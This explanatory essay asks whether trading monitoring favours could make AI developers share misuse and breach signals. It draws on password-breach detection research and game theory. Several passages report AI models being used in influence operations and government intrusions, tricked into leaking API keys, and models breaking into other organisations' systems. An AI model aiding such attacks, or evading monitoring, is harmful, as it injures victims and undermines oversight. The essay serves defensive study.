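# Can exchanging monitoring favours make AI developers share signs of misuse and breaches?

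## Why AI developers hold back signs of misuse and breaches

Companies that build and sell large AI models monitor how customers use them and watch their own networks for intruders. They find misuse signals, which are evidence that someone is using an AI system for harm or against its terms, such as a pattern of accounts, a type of prompt or a network address. They also find breach signals, which are evidence that someone broke into a developer's systems or that a developer's models broke into someone else's. Either kind can matter as much to a competitor as to the company that finds it. But developers have reasons to keep this evidence to themselves, especially when the incident is their own. Could an arrangement among rivals make a developer's incentive to report its own incidents depend on how much it invests in monitoring others?

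When a developer bans a malicious actor, a competitor may hold the evidence of what that actor does elsewhere. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, banned a cluster of accounts that were generating comments for X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan, and named the operation "A2Z" (OpenAI, 2024). In April 2025, its competitor Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" business whose operator had used the Claude models to run more than a hundred bot accounts on the same two platforms. Claude wrote the replies and also picked which posts each bot should like, share or ignore, according to the report. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* tied both operations to the same actor and thanked Anthropic for the reporting that had made the connection possible.

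It is unclear whether the actor moved from one service to the other after the ban. OpenAI presented the case as an example of how such actors "hop between models", but Axios, in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), interpreted it as the actor using both tools. In either case, each company saw only part of the actor's activity.

### Telling a rival about its trouble, and telling it about one's own

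A developer sends a peer alert when it tells another developer about evidence of that other developer's incident. It makes a self-report when it tells others about its own. People call both "sharing", and the A2Z case shows why the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's account was a self-report, since it described misuse of Claude, but OpenAI found information in it about a customer that OpenAI had once banned. A self-report can therefore alert a company that needs the information, even if nobody addressed the report to that company.

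Even when it works as intended, a scheme that rewards developers for warning each other doesn't make them more likely to report their own breaches. Suppose a group of developers awards a credit for every useful alert a member sends and deducts one for every alert it receives. A company with good investigators could build up credits while keeping quiet about the theft of its own model.

A monitoring favour is work one party does to look for signs of trouble on another's behalf, which differs from passing on what it happens to find. This work takes effort even in months when it turns up nothing, so a scheme that rewards only alerts may give too little reward for the monitoring that produces them.

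Sometimes a third party alerts the developers to misuse. Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that an intruder spent about a month using Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and took 150 gigabytes of data. When Claude's help was not enough, the intruder asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the Claude conversations while looking for traces of attacks online. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts, thanked Gambit for contacting it and said its own tools had refused the requests. Claims Journal did not report whether the two developers discussed the case with each other.

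### What disclosure costs, and what it brings in

Developers hold back partly because reporting a breach can hurt them. A developer that admits a break-in can expect bad press and the loss of some customers. People whose data was stolen may sue, and a regulator may open an inquiry. Staff also have to write up the damage when they could be repairing it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The brief is good evidence of what developers worry about. It is poor evidence of how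 much those worries change what they do, because the Forum speaks for the companies that would carry those duties and gives no figures for how much anyone withholds.

Disclosed information can also spread further than the developer intended. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a 2025 paper on the two countries' government AI safety institutes, says that companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property, and expects them to withhold information wherever the law allows if an institute shares it too freely. This concern is stronger when the information goes to a rival, because a rival can use what it learns.

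Developers also hold back to protect their detection methods. To explain how it caught someone, a developer has to reveal part of how it detects misuse, and abusers follow public reports. OpenAI found that one scam network had started removing em dashes from its text after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing. Telling a competitor privately exposes less than a public debate does, but each extra reader adds some risk.

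A peer alert spares its sender most of the embarrassment of a self-report, but it still takes an investigator's time and helps a competitor. It may also expose what *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls "proprietary model information or sensitive operational data". When an abuser uses two models at once, the sender also faces some of the drawbacks of a self-report, because the alert can reveal that its own model was misused. Had Anthropic discovered the Mexican intrusions first, a useful warning to OpenAI would have had to mention that Claude had already run thousands of commands on government networks.

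Sharing does have some real benefits, however. A developer that sends an alert can learn something in return. After OpenAI (2024) shared what it had learned about an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the case belonged to a network Meta had disrupted in December 2022. OpenAI could not have established that from its own logs. Developers also see different stages of an operation from everyone else. Social media companies can spot an influence campaign once its posts circulate, but Anthropic said, in a remark carried by the radio station WDBO, that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". The policy report *AI Integrity* (2026) argues more generally that pooling information would let each developer learn of attack patterns and weaknesses that others had already encountered.

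A warning about misuse can be very valuable for a short time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys for several AI providers. Software uses these keys to access a model. In a follow-on campaign, the attacker tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, changing little from one target to the next. The first company to notice had a warning that all the others could have used that week. The report came out in September and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it had shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate" before then. A rival that relied on the published report could have waited nine months to learn of the earliest cases.

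A developer gains less from reporting its own incidents. It gets to give its account first, and it may get help. It may also report out of a sense of duty, which is the reason Anthropic gives for publishing misuse of its services. Lawmakers can add incentives. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of Indian telecoms, suggests protection from liability for good-faith reports, easier compliance for companies that manage risks early, and access to anonymised findings from across the industry. The last of these is already close to a trade, because a company would share its own incident and learn about everyone else's.

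### Why two developers may both stay silent

When a company discloses signs of misuse or a breach, most of the benefit goes to others, but the company bears the downside. Suppose developers A and B each hold evidence that would be worth 3 to the other, and the sender would lose 1 by sharing it.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
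| **A stays silent** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by staying silent whether B shares (3 against 2) or stays silent (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had shared. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Here each developer would like to free-ride on the other, so neither contributes anything the other could benefit from.

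Repeated dealings can make sharing worthwhile. Suppose the same situation arises every month, and each developer shares until the first time the other stays silent, then stops for good. The outcome depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values the next month relative to this one. A more patient developer has a higher δ. Sharing forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), while staying silent is worth 3 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as silence whenever δ is at least 1/3. In general, δ must be at least what a developer loses by disclosing divided by what the other gains.

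That ratio explains much of the difference between alerts and self-reports. If the evidence is about the sender's own break-in, and disclosing it costs the sender 4 in lawsuits and lost customers while the rival still gains 3, the required discount factor rises to 4/3. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so two rational developers will never share such evidence, however patient they are. With six members, each report helps five others, so each member loses 4 by reporting and gains 15 from the others' reports, and the required discount factor falls to 4/15. In theory, then, even costly self-reports can survive among enough rivals.

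But the arithmetic assumes that everyone notices at once when a developer fails to report. That assumption is weak for self-reports, because a developer that conceals a break-in looks just like one that hasn't had a break-in, so the others don't know to punish it. Much therefore depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone else finds an incident a developer conceals. If rivals spend more on watching one another, that chance presumably rises and concealment becomes less attractive. This is the most promising way for monitoring others to lead to self-reporting, but it differs from rewarding self-reports directly.

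Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works on such problems by designing rules under which self-interested parties choose what the designer wants. One family of rules is favour exchange, in which help given now earns help later, without money. Nanda and Reiter (2025) propose such an exchange for computer security in *Incentivizing Collaborative Breach Detection*. Websites would barter the work of watching for each other's stolen passwords, so that a site that watches more for others gets better protection itself. They started from the observation that it was unclear why any site would do this work for another. *AI Security Priorities* leaves the AI version of this question open, listing "participation incentives" as a subject for research.

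### Sharing, reporting and responding

Even with the right incentives, developers could build the wrong channel. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its May 2026 brief that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is the continuing, multidirectional exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary, and its purpose is learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. A law or an agreement generally requires it, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mainly by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

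The Frontier Model Forum handles voluntary information sharing, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum wants near misses and other early warnings to be shared voluntarily, and it cautions that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

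Peer alerts fit easily under information sharing. A self-report to rivals is harder to classify: a specific event triggers it, as with incident reporting, but it goes to competitors and no law need require it. This matters in practice because if telling peers means telling the regulator, a developer has much more to lose by self-reporting, and a favour exchange would have to offer that much more in return. But a developer that must report to the regulator anyway has less to lose by telling its peers. The Forum stresses the first effect, as one would expect from its membership, but the second deserves as much attention.

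Most of the evidence on whether exchanging favours can lead companies to disclose more comes from outside AI. Simulations of the password scheme can show whether its rules reward the sites that do more watching, if sites and attackers behave as programmed, but not whether companies would join. Economic theory can identify when self-interested parties will keep trading favours or tell a rival about a breach, though its answers depend on what it assumes each party can observe. Laboratory experiments test real people, but with small stakes and over short periods. Companies have much more to lose in industries where rivals pool data or inspect one another, but laws and regulators usually played a part too, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the exchange itself. The most direct evidence is the conduct of AI developers themselves, including after their models broke into other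 organisations' systems in 2026. However, there are few cases, most are reported by the companies themselves, and any incidents that developers successfully concealed are missing.

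## How websites could trade the work of watching for stolen passwords

Websites normally store passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are easy to compute from a password but hard to turn back into one. A thief who copies the database has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Hashing makes this slow and computationally demanding, but as *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) points out, it gives a site no way to detect that someone is misusing the stolen passwords. Nanda and Reiter, whose June 2025 preprint Duke University lists as *Incentivizing Collaboration for Detection of Credential Database Breaches*, cite an average of 229 days to discover breaches that begin with stolen credentials.

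*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes an alarm for this kind of theft. For each account, the site stores several decoy passwords, or honeywords, beside the real one. The user doesn't know the honeywords, so never types them. A thief who unscrambles the whole list can't tell which password is real, and trying to log in with a honeyword alerts the site's operators that someone has their database. With 19 honeywords per account, a thief who picks at random has a 95% chance of choosing a decoy on the first try, provided the decoys look as plausible as the real password.

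Many people use the same password on several sites. Thieves already try stolen passwords at other sites to break into more accounts, which is known as credential stuffing. This also lets them sort real passwords from decoys. Suppose a thief steals the password file from an online bookshop and finds twenty possible passwords for a customer who also has an account at a travel site. The thief tries them at the travel site, and one works. The travel site has no record of the bookshop's honeywords, so they register only as failed logins. The thief can then log in at the bookshop with the right password without setting off an alarm.

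The bookshop could catch the thief if it knew which wrong passwords people were entering at the travel site. It can't see them itself, so it needs the travel site to watch on its behalf.

### Watching for another site's passwords

The bookshop can't just send the travel site its list of passwords, because the travel site could use them or have them stolen. Wang and Reiter, in *Using Amnesia to Detect Credential Database Breaches*, designed a protocol that avoids this. The bookshop picks an account, encrypts the hashes of all that account's passwords, both real and decoy, and sends them to the travel site with something that identifies the user, such as an email address. The travel site stores this encrypted list. Each time someone enters a wrong password for that user, the site combines it with the list and sends the result to the bookshop. If the wrong password is on the bookshop's list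 for that account, the bookshop learns which one it was; otherwise, it learns nothing about the password.

The travel site sends no reply when a login succeeds. If it did, a dishonest bookshop could fill its list with guesses and wait for the travel site to confirm one. This rule weakens detection only slightly, because a thief will usually enter several decoys before reaching the password that works.

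The bookshop then treats the wrong password as if someone had typed it at the bookshop. In Juels and Rivest's scheme, a separate server called a honeychecker records which password is real and raises the alarm when someone enters another one. Wang and Reiter thought this assumed too much, because a site that can keep one server safe from a thief who copies everything else should be able to protect the passwords in the first place.

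Under Amnesia, the site itself doesn't know which password is real. It marks some of the passwords on each list, always including the last one used to log in. After a successful login, it sometimes redraws the marks. The password just used keeps its mark, and every other password gets one with a fixed probability. If a thief logs in with a decoy, the redraw may leave the real password unmarked, and the site then detects the breach when the real user next logs in.

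Suppose the site redraws the marks after 90% of logins and gives each of the other passwords a 20% chance of a mark. A thief who logs in once with a decoy leaves the real password unmarked 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The site applies the same test to replies from other sites, so if the travel site's reply matches an unmarked password on the bookshop's list, the bookshop has detected its own breach.

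Nobody at the travel site has to decide whether to send an alert. Its software replies to every failed login on a watched account, and only the bookshop can tell which replies reveal a theft. This avoids much of the awkwardness of warning a competitor. But because only the bookshop learns of the theft, the protocol automates the peer alert while leaving the bookshop free to decide whether to report the theft publicly.

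The travel site can't forge an alert either, so a rival doing the monitoring couldn't frighten the bookshop with a false report. To send a matching reply, it would have to know a password on the bookshop's list. It might know a customer's real password, but if the bookshop's database hasn't been stolen, that password still has its mark and sets off no alarm. The honeywords are practically impossible to guess without the database.

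Wang and Reiter describe Tripwire, an earlier project in which researchers registered decoy accounts at many websites, each tied to an email account with the same password. A login to one of the email accounts suggested that someone had breached the matching website. But some websites would not trust the researchers' evidence, which made it harder to get them to act. Amnesia has an advantage here because its evidence is a password that the site itself made up.

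However, the protocol doesn't prevent a watcher from accepting the encrypted list and never replying. The bookshop can be sure that any alert it gets is genuine, but a lack of alerts doesn't guarantee that it hasn't been breached.

### Why the watcher had no reason to help

Watching a single account takes little computation or bandwidth. Wang and Reiter measured replies of about a kilobyte that took no more than 10 milliseconds to compute. Storing 100,000 encrypted lists would take about 32 gigabytes, even with more than four thousand passwords on each.

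Covering just 10% of Gmail's users, with one watcher per account, would put about 180 million lists on other companies' computers. Attacks add to the load because each failed login triggers a reply. Wang and Reiter used figures from a password-guessing campaign in 2019 and 2020, in which the most aggressive attacks averaged 335 attempts per hour on each targeted account and reached about a fifth of an organisation's accounts. They estimated that a computer with two processor cores could handle about 10,700 lists under such an attack. By that estimate, the Gmail lists would need roughly 17,000 such computers if attackers hit all the watchers at once.

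The site that watches does all this work and the other site gets the protection, so each site would do best to free-ride on the others' watching.

Wang and Reiter saw one natural exception in the many sites that let users reset a password through a link sent to their email. A breach at Google would endanger accounts at those sites, so they might, for their own sake, watch for passwords stolen from Google. For other sites, Wang and Reiter suggested payments from the sites that wanted watching, or lower insurance premiums for sites that agreed to watch for each other. They left open how the arrangement could sustain itself.

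Nanda and Reiter found another reason in the password reuse that caused the problem. Because the bookshop and the travel site share customers, a thief who steals passwords from either site can sort them at the other. Each site can therefore offer something the other needs, so they can barter.

Each site shares the same number of customers with the other, but those customers can matter more to one site than to the other. Suppose the bookshop has 20,000 customers, the travel site has 10 million, and 10,000 people use both. A thief could sort half of the bookshop's accounts at the travel site, but only one in a thousand of the travel site's accounts at the bookshop. The travel site would probably care more about partners that share more of its customers. One site may also be more likely to be robbed than the other.

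Barter requires at least some exposure in both directions. If thieves could sort the bookshop's passwords at the travel site but couldn't sort the travel site's passwords at the bookshop, the travel site would gain nothing from the bookshop's monitoring and would want something else in return. Similarly, AI developers could trade monitoring in this way only if signs of each developer's trouble appeared where the other could see them.

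### How much protection a watched account gives

To trade favours, a site has to know what a favour is worth. Nanda and Reiter measure this by the damage a thief could expect to do without running into a watched account.

Suppose the robbed site shares n users with another site, and the other site watches k of those users' accounts. The thief knows which users the sites share but not which accounts the other site watches. The thief chooses a number f of shared users and tries their stolen passwords at the other site. If none of the f accounts is among those watched, the thief gains f accounts. If even one is, the thief gains nothing. The risk is the thief's expected gain with the best choice of f:

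**risk(n, k) = the largest value, over all f, of f × C(n − k, f) / C(n, f)**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the probability that all f accounts are unwatched. The formula applies when the robbed site knows which users it shares and picks the watched accounts at random from them.

A thief who tries more accounts could gain more but is also more likely to hit a watched one. If two of ten shared users' accounts are watched and the thief tries three, the chance that all three are unwatched is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 46.7%, for an expected gain of 1.4 accounts. Trying two accounts would give 1.24, and trying four would give 1.33, so three is the thief's best choice.

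The following is an illustrative calculation for ten shared users.

| Accounts watched (k) | Thief's best number to try (f) | Chance that none is watched | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 46.7% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 46.7% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 33.3% | 0.67 |

Watching one of the ten accounts removes three quarters of the risk, but adding a fourth removes only about 2.7% of the original risk. The first makes the most difference because the thief doesn't know which account is watched and so has to hold back on all ten.

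A site therefore benefits from spreading its protection across partners. Suppose it shares ten users with each of four other sites and can get four accounts watched in total. The risks at the four partners add up to about 30.7 if all the watched accounts are at one partner, but to 10 if there is one at each.

The measure simplifies a real attack. It counts every account tried as a gain for the thief, although some customers will have used different passwords on the two sites. It also counts the thief's gain as zero after any attempt on a watched account, although the thief might guess the real password first and trigger no alert. The measure is a reasonable guide to where protection is weak, but it doesn't forecast losses.

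### How sites decide whom to help

In Nanda and Reiter's scheme, each site decides how much monitoring it can do and divides that into slots, each of which lets another site place one account under watch. From time to time, a site reallocates its slots among its partners, which Nanda and Reiter call making a bid. The partners use the slots they receive and consider how much help they got when they reallocate their own. No central authority assigns the slots, because to do that well it would need private and constantly changing information about every site, and the sites would have to let it decide how to use their computers.

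The bidding rule is proportional response, in which each party gives more help to those who have helped it more. It comes from research on BitTorrent, where people downloading a file send each other pieces of it. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) showed that the system worked more like an auction than the tit-for-tat many people had assumed. Each user's program gave equal shares of its upload capacity to the few users who had sent it the most, and one more share to a user chosen at random. A user therefore gained nothing by sending more than the minimum needed to be among those few. One program, BitTyrant, looked for that minimum. Another, BitThief, tried to download without uploading at all by collecting as many of the random shares as it could.

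Levin and colleagues replaced the auction with a simple proportion. If a user has B units of capacity to give, and partner j sent b_j units in the previous round, then partner j receives:

**B × b_j / (total sent by all partners)**

Under this rule, sending more always brings more in return. Pretending to be several users doesn't help, because six identities that each send one unit get the same total as a single identity that sends six units. In tests on 21 live downloads, the researchers' program was much faster than standard BitTorrent in all but one.

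Levin and colleagues found that a user with complete information about everyone's capacity and contributions could sometimes do better by deviating from the rule. But in their simulations, this increased download speed by well under 1%, even though the ideal strategy divided bandwidth quite differently. Users of a real network don't have that information, and without it, following the rule is close to the best a selfish user can do.

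Password monitoring differs from file sharing in two ways that affect the rule. Units of bandwidth are interchangeable, but a monitoring slot is worth more at a site with many shared users. A brief gap in monitoring may also be all a thief needs, whereas a slightly slower download does little harm. Nanda and Reiter therefore consider how much protection the slots provide as well as how many there are.

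The resulting split is much more even than a plain proportion would give. Suppose, for example, that a site has 30 slots to give and shares the same number of users with each of three partners, which gave it 1, 2 and 3 slots in the last round.

| Slots the partner gave | Slots it gets back under a plain proportion | Slots it gets back under Nanda and Reiter's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
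| 3 | 15 | 11 |

The last column adds up to 29 because slots come in whole numbers. A partner that gave three times as much as another gets back only about 38% more. If the first partner had given nothing, it would still have received 3 slots, whereas a proportional split would have given it none.

Helping partners that have given nothing lets new exchanges begin. If each site gave help strictly in proportion to what it had received, two sites that had never helped each other would never start. Levin and colleagues faced the same problem, so their program set aside a fifth of its bandwidth for trying out new partners. A newcomer to the password scheme gets some protection at once and can then earn more.

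But the mildness of the rule also makes free-riding easier. Suppose a site shares a hundred users with a partner. If it contributes nothing, it gets 3 slots, which by the risk formula reduce its risk there from 100 to 10.4, or by about 90%. If it contributes 3 slots, it gets 11, which reduce the risk to 3.0, or by 97%. The contributor's remaining risk is less than a third of the free-rider's, which may matter a lot to a company that fears a serious breach. A company that cares less might decide that 90% is good enough. Nanda and Reiter ran simulations to see whether sites still gain by contributing more when everyone follows the rule.

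A milder rule may also make fake identities more useful, because Levin and colleagues' proof that they bring no benefit depends on strict proportionality. If the first slot a partner gives earns more than the third, a company could gain by posing as three small partners, provided the others believed that all three had the same users. That would be hard for established websites with known customers, but easier in a large network that anyone can join.

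### What the scheme takes for granted

Nanda and Reiter assume that sites are selfish only in how they bid. Each site divides its slots to protect itself as well as it can, but if it promises a partner ten slots, it watches ten accounts. This is a large assumption, because a site could save money by accepting requests and ignoring them. Nanda and Reiter note that a site could audit its partners, and they think it is fair to assume honest watching among sites that work together conscientiously to defend themselves. That may be true of a small group with reputations to protect, but it is less convincing for competitors who would benefit from each other's bad luck.

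The scheme also needs no trusted third party, which makes it easier to start. But without someone to hold both sides' offers, two sites can't fairly exchange slots at the same moment, so one has to give first with no guarantee of getting anything back. Neither site can see its partner's total capacity or what the partner receives from others, so a site that gets few slots can't tell whether its partner is holding back or has few to give.

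Each site needs to know how many users it shares with each partner. It can find out through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Another version reveals only the number of common entries. This protects users' privacy better, but the site doesn't learn which of its users have accounts at the partner, so it will waste some slots on people whose passwords no thief would try there. If half of the bookshop's customers used the travel site, the bookshop would waste about half of its slots there.

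Even with perfect private set intersection, watching can expose some information about users. The watcher learns from a request that a person probably has an account at the other site, and each reply shows that someone has just tried to log in as that person. Wang and Reiter suggest sending some requests for people who have no account, to hide who has one, and sending some replies at random times, to hide when someone tries to log in. Both measures add to the work of watching.

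Amnesia also assumes limits on the thief, who can copy everything the robbed site stores, more than once if necessary, but can't change the site's software or stored data. A thief who could change them could switch off the alarm. The thief also mustn't be able to block messages between the robbed site and an honest watcher. The watcher has to limit failed logins, and Wang and Reiter cite an official US recommendation of no more than 100 consecutive failures on one account. If the robbed site has 5,000 honeywords for that account, the thief can rule out at most 2% of them before reaching the limit. Without a limit, a thief who can keep copying the site's current marks could sort the whole list while trying only marked passwords, which raise no alert.

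Some thieves won't need to try passwords at another site. As *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) explains, a thief may already have a user's passwords from earlier breaches or from phishing (tricking people into revealing them). The thief can compare those passwords with the stolen list and pick out the real one without causing any failed logins that someone might notice. Honeywords that resemble the real password would make this comparison harder, but an outsider could also guess them more easily, which might set off an alarm at the site when nobody had stolen its list.

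## What simulations of the password scheme found

Because the bidding rule is so generous to sites that contribute nothing, a company might ask why it should contribute. Nanda and Reiter ran three tests that bear on this. In the first, one of four sites tried to do better than the rule. In the second, a thief planned an attack around the monitoring. The third used data from thousands of real websites whose passwords had leaked.

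All the results come from the June 2025 preprint. Duke's record under the changed title has the same date and lists no journal or conference. Nanda's website lists only the preprint under its original title.

### Four sites and half a billion auctions

The first test used model checking, which methodically explores a system's possible behaviours. Existing tools couldn't handle the number of possibilities, so Nanda and Reiter wrote their own. Each run, which they called an auction, had four sites, 400 users and ten bids after the sites' opening bids. They ran about 500 million auctions, varying how popular one target site was, how much monitoring each site offered and how long sites remembered past help.

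In the simulations, a site's capacity is a multiple of its number of users, so a site with capacity 1 has one monitoring slot for every user. The target had all 400 users at its most popular and about 100 at its least popular. At capacity 0.2, it would have 80 slots at its most popular and about 20 at its least popular.

The target's risk fell as it offered more monitoring, whatever its popularity. This is the most direct evidence that a site can protect itself by monitoring for others. Less popular sites generally had a lower risk relative to the number of accounts they shared, so the rule didn't exclude them. But the least popular site's risk rose when it offered 0.2 slots per user, which gave it only about 20 slots to trade with three partners.

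With so many auctions, even trivial differences pass a test of statistical significance. One difference passed easily but explained only about four millionths of the variation in risk. The tests therefore can't show whether a company would care about an effect.

More privacy also meant less security in the test. Sites had a higher risk when private set intersection revealed only how many users they shared, not which ones. Suppose the bookshop has 200 customers, of whom 100 also use the travel site, and can have the travel site watch ten accounts. If it knows who the 100 are, it can choose all ten from among them, and the risk formula gives a thief an expected gain of 3.3 accounts. If it knows only the number, it has to choose from all 200, and the thief's expected gain rises to almost 7.

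### Whether a site could do better by ignoring the rule

A site that wants to offer monitoring might still prefer to divide it differently than the rule prescribes. Nanda and Reiter therefore let the target ignore the rule and search for its best bid, looking up to three bids ahead, while the other three sites kept following the rule.

Timing could give such a site an advantage. Suppose the bookshop knows that the travel site is about to reallocate its slots. It could give the travel site an unusually large number of slots just beforehand, collect the reward, and then move them to whichever partner was due to reallocate next. The results depended on how far the target could exploit timing in this way.

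| What the target could do | Share of bids in which it did better than under the rule | Median reduction in risk in those bids |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choose when to bid nor know who would bid next | 48.3% | 7.5% |
| Know who would bid next | 62.0% | 8.0% |
| Choose when to bid | 64.5% | 10.4% |
| Both | 71.7% | 11.6% |

These figures come from auctions where sites could bid in any order. When the order was tightly restricted, so that the next bidder was often obvious, a target with both abilities did better in 79.9% of bids, by a median of 15%.

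Across all bids in the first row of the table, including those in which the target did no better, the median improvement was zero. Nanda and Reiter therefore recommend preventing sites from choosing when to bid or predicting who will bid next. To hide the order, they suggest a randomness beacon, a public source of unpredictable random numbers. If each new number determines who bids next, no site can prepare for a particular partner's turn. Companies that reviewed each other's contributions could likewise hold their reviews on dates that nobody knew in advance.

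Each site kept a running average of the help it had received, so that a partner couldn't gain much from a sudden burst of generosity. When the order was hidden, sites couldn't choose or predict the timing of bids, and the length of their partners' memories made no detectable difference to the target's risk.

The target gained most from calculating its own bids when it offered much less monitoring than its partners. In the cases that Nanda and Reiter show in detail, the largest median gain was about 1.3% of the accounts at risk, for a target at capacity 0.2 whose partners were at capacity 1. They argue that such a site would do better to offer more monitoring, because the work of finding the best bid grows exponentially with the number of bids it looks ahead. Their argument is reasonable if the site has to search every possibility. But BitTyrant exploited BitTorrent with little computation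 and no such search, and someone might find a similar shortcut here.

The test also covers only one calculating site at a time, over a short horizon. It gives good reason to think that a single site has little to gain by deviating from the rule when everyone else follows it, but it doesn't show what would happen if several sites deviated together, or if one spent months building a partner's trust in order to exploit it later.

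### A thief who plans around the monitoring

The second test added a clever thief, because a lower calculated risk might not stop one. It had ten sites and 1,000 users, and every site followed the bidding rule. The thief had copied the target's password database and tried the passwords at the other sites, aiming to collect as many accounts as possible without touching a watched one.

Nanda and Reiter simulated a powerful thief who knew which users had accounts at which sites and how many slots each site had, and who could anticipate how the sites might reallocate those slots. If none of the accounts the thief tried was watched, the thief gained all of them, as if everyone reused passwords. The target didn't know about the theft and kept bidding as before. Real losses would probably be lower than the test suggests, provided that the watchers did their monitoring.

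How much the most popular site gained by offering more monitoring depended on how much its partners offered. When its partners were at capacity 2, raising its own capacity from 1 to 3 cut its losses from 2.7% of its vulnerable accounts to about 1.2%, and raising it further did not reduce them. When its partners were at capacity 1, its losses hardly changed, however much it offered.

A likely reason is that partners can't return slots they don't have. Suppose the travel site has 100 slots and nine partners that have helped it equally, so each gets about 11. If the bookshop doubles its help, a plain proportional rule would raise its share to 20 slots, at the expense of the other eight partners. Nanda and Reiter's milder rule would give it fewer than 20. But if the travel site doubles its capacity, it can give every partner twice as many slots.

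Nanda and Reiter expect this dependence to produce an upward spiral. When one site offers more monitoring, its partners are better protected and can earn more by increasing their own contributions. If they do, they have more to give back, which gives the first site a reason to increase its contribution again. In their account, popular sites drive the early gains, but unpopular sites also have an incentive to take part, and both end up with comparable protection.

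The most popular site's results support only part of this account. When its partners are at capacity 2, the site has a good reason to go to 3, and the partners then have more to gain from it. But when they are at capacity 1, it has almost no reason to raise its own. If every site were in the same position, a group that started at capacity 1 would stay there, even though all its members would be safer at a higher level. The smaller sites might raise their capacity first if they gained more from doing so. Otherwise, members would have to agree on a higher minimum when they set up the exchange.

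The spiral can also stall at a higher capacity. Once the most popular site reaches capacity 3 while its partners remain at 2, it gains nothing by raising its capacity alone. The partners would have to raise theirs first, and each would have to find that worthwhile.

Whether an increase in capacity is worthwhile also depends on the storage and computing power it needs, which the risk measure leaves out. A site with 1,000 users, all of whom have accounts elsewhere, would have to provide 2,000 more slots to go from capacity 1 to 3. If a thief then stole its passwords, it would lose about 12 accounts instead of 27. By Wang and Reiter's measurements, 2,000 encrypted lists would take up about 0.64 gigabytes, and even under a heavy attack they would use only about a fifth of the processing power of a two-core computer. Most companies would probably accept that to save 15 accounts.

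The same saving would be much less attractive if each slot required a person's time. An AI developer can automate some monitoring, but it may need an investigator to decide whether a suspicious account is evidence of a problem at a competitor. Applying the password results to AI companies would require a new estimate of how much work each favour takes and how much harm it prevents.

### Thousands of websites from a real leak

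Four or ten sites with invented users may not resemble the internet, so Nanda and Reiter based the third test on the Cit0day leak, a collection of stolen data from about 8,000 websites and 74 million accounts. They used it to simulate where real people had accounts and how often they reused passwords. Model checking would have taken too much computation at this scale, so they simulated particular attacks instead of exploring every possibility.

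The median rate of password reuse was above 0.94, so the second test's assumption that everyone reuses passwords was nearly true for these sites. But the sites may not be typical, since every one in the collection had suffered a data breach, and people may take less care with passwords at sites they consider unimportant.

Even so, the thief took well under 1% of the vulnerable accounts. For a site of average size, 1% would be at most about 92 accounts. Because monitoring is spread over so many sites, a thief can try only a few accounts at each before the risk of hitting a monitored one becomes too high.

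But extra capacity beyond a modest level barely helped a site. This fits the risk formula. If two sites share 100 users, going from 11 watched accounts to 20 lowers the risk only from about 3.0 accounts to 1.6, and watching another seven lowers it by less than half an account.

This is good for security but weakens the incentive to monitor more. A site that already offers a modest amount of monitoring is so well protected that it has little selfish reason to offer more. Watching more for others therefore improves a site's own protection mainly when the site monitors little to begin with. That may be enough for passwords, where modest monitoring works well, but it would be a problem in a setting where good detection required every participant to keep investing heavily.

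A few large AI developers are closer in number to the ten sites of the second test than to the thousands in Cit0day. Each would depend heavily on what a few others offered, so the difficulty of getting everyone to move from capacity 1 to capacity 2 is probably more relevant to them than the excellent protection in the larger simulation. Nanda and Reiter also showed that their algorithm could handle millions of sites, but computing power is unlikely to limit an exchange among six companies.

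### Whether companies would join and watch honestly

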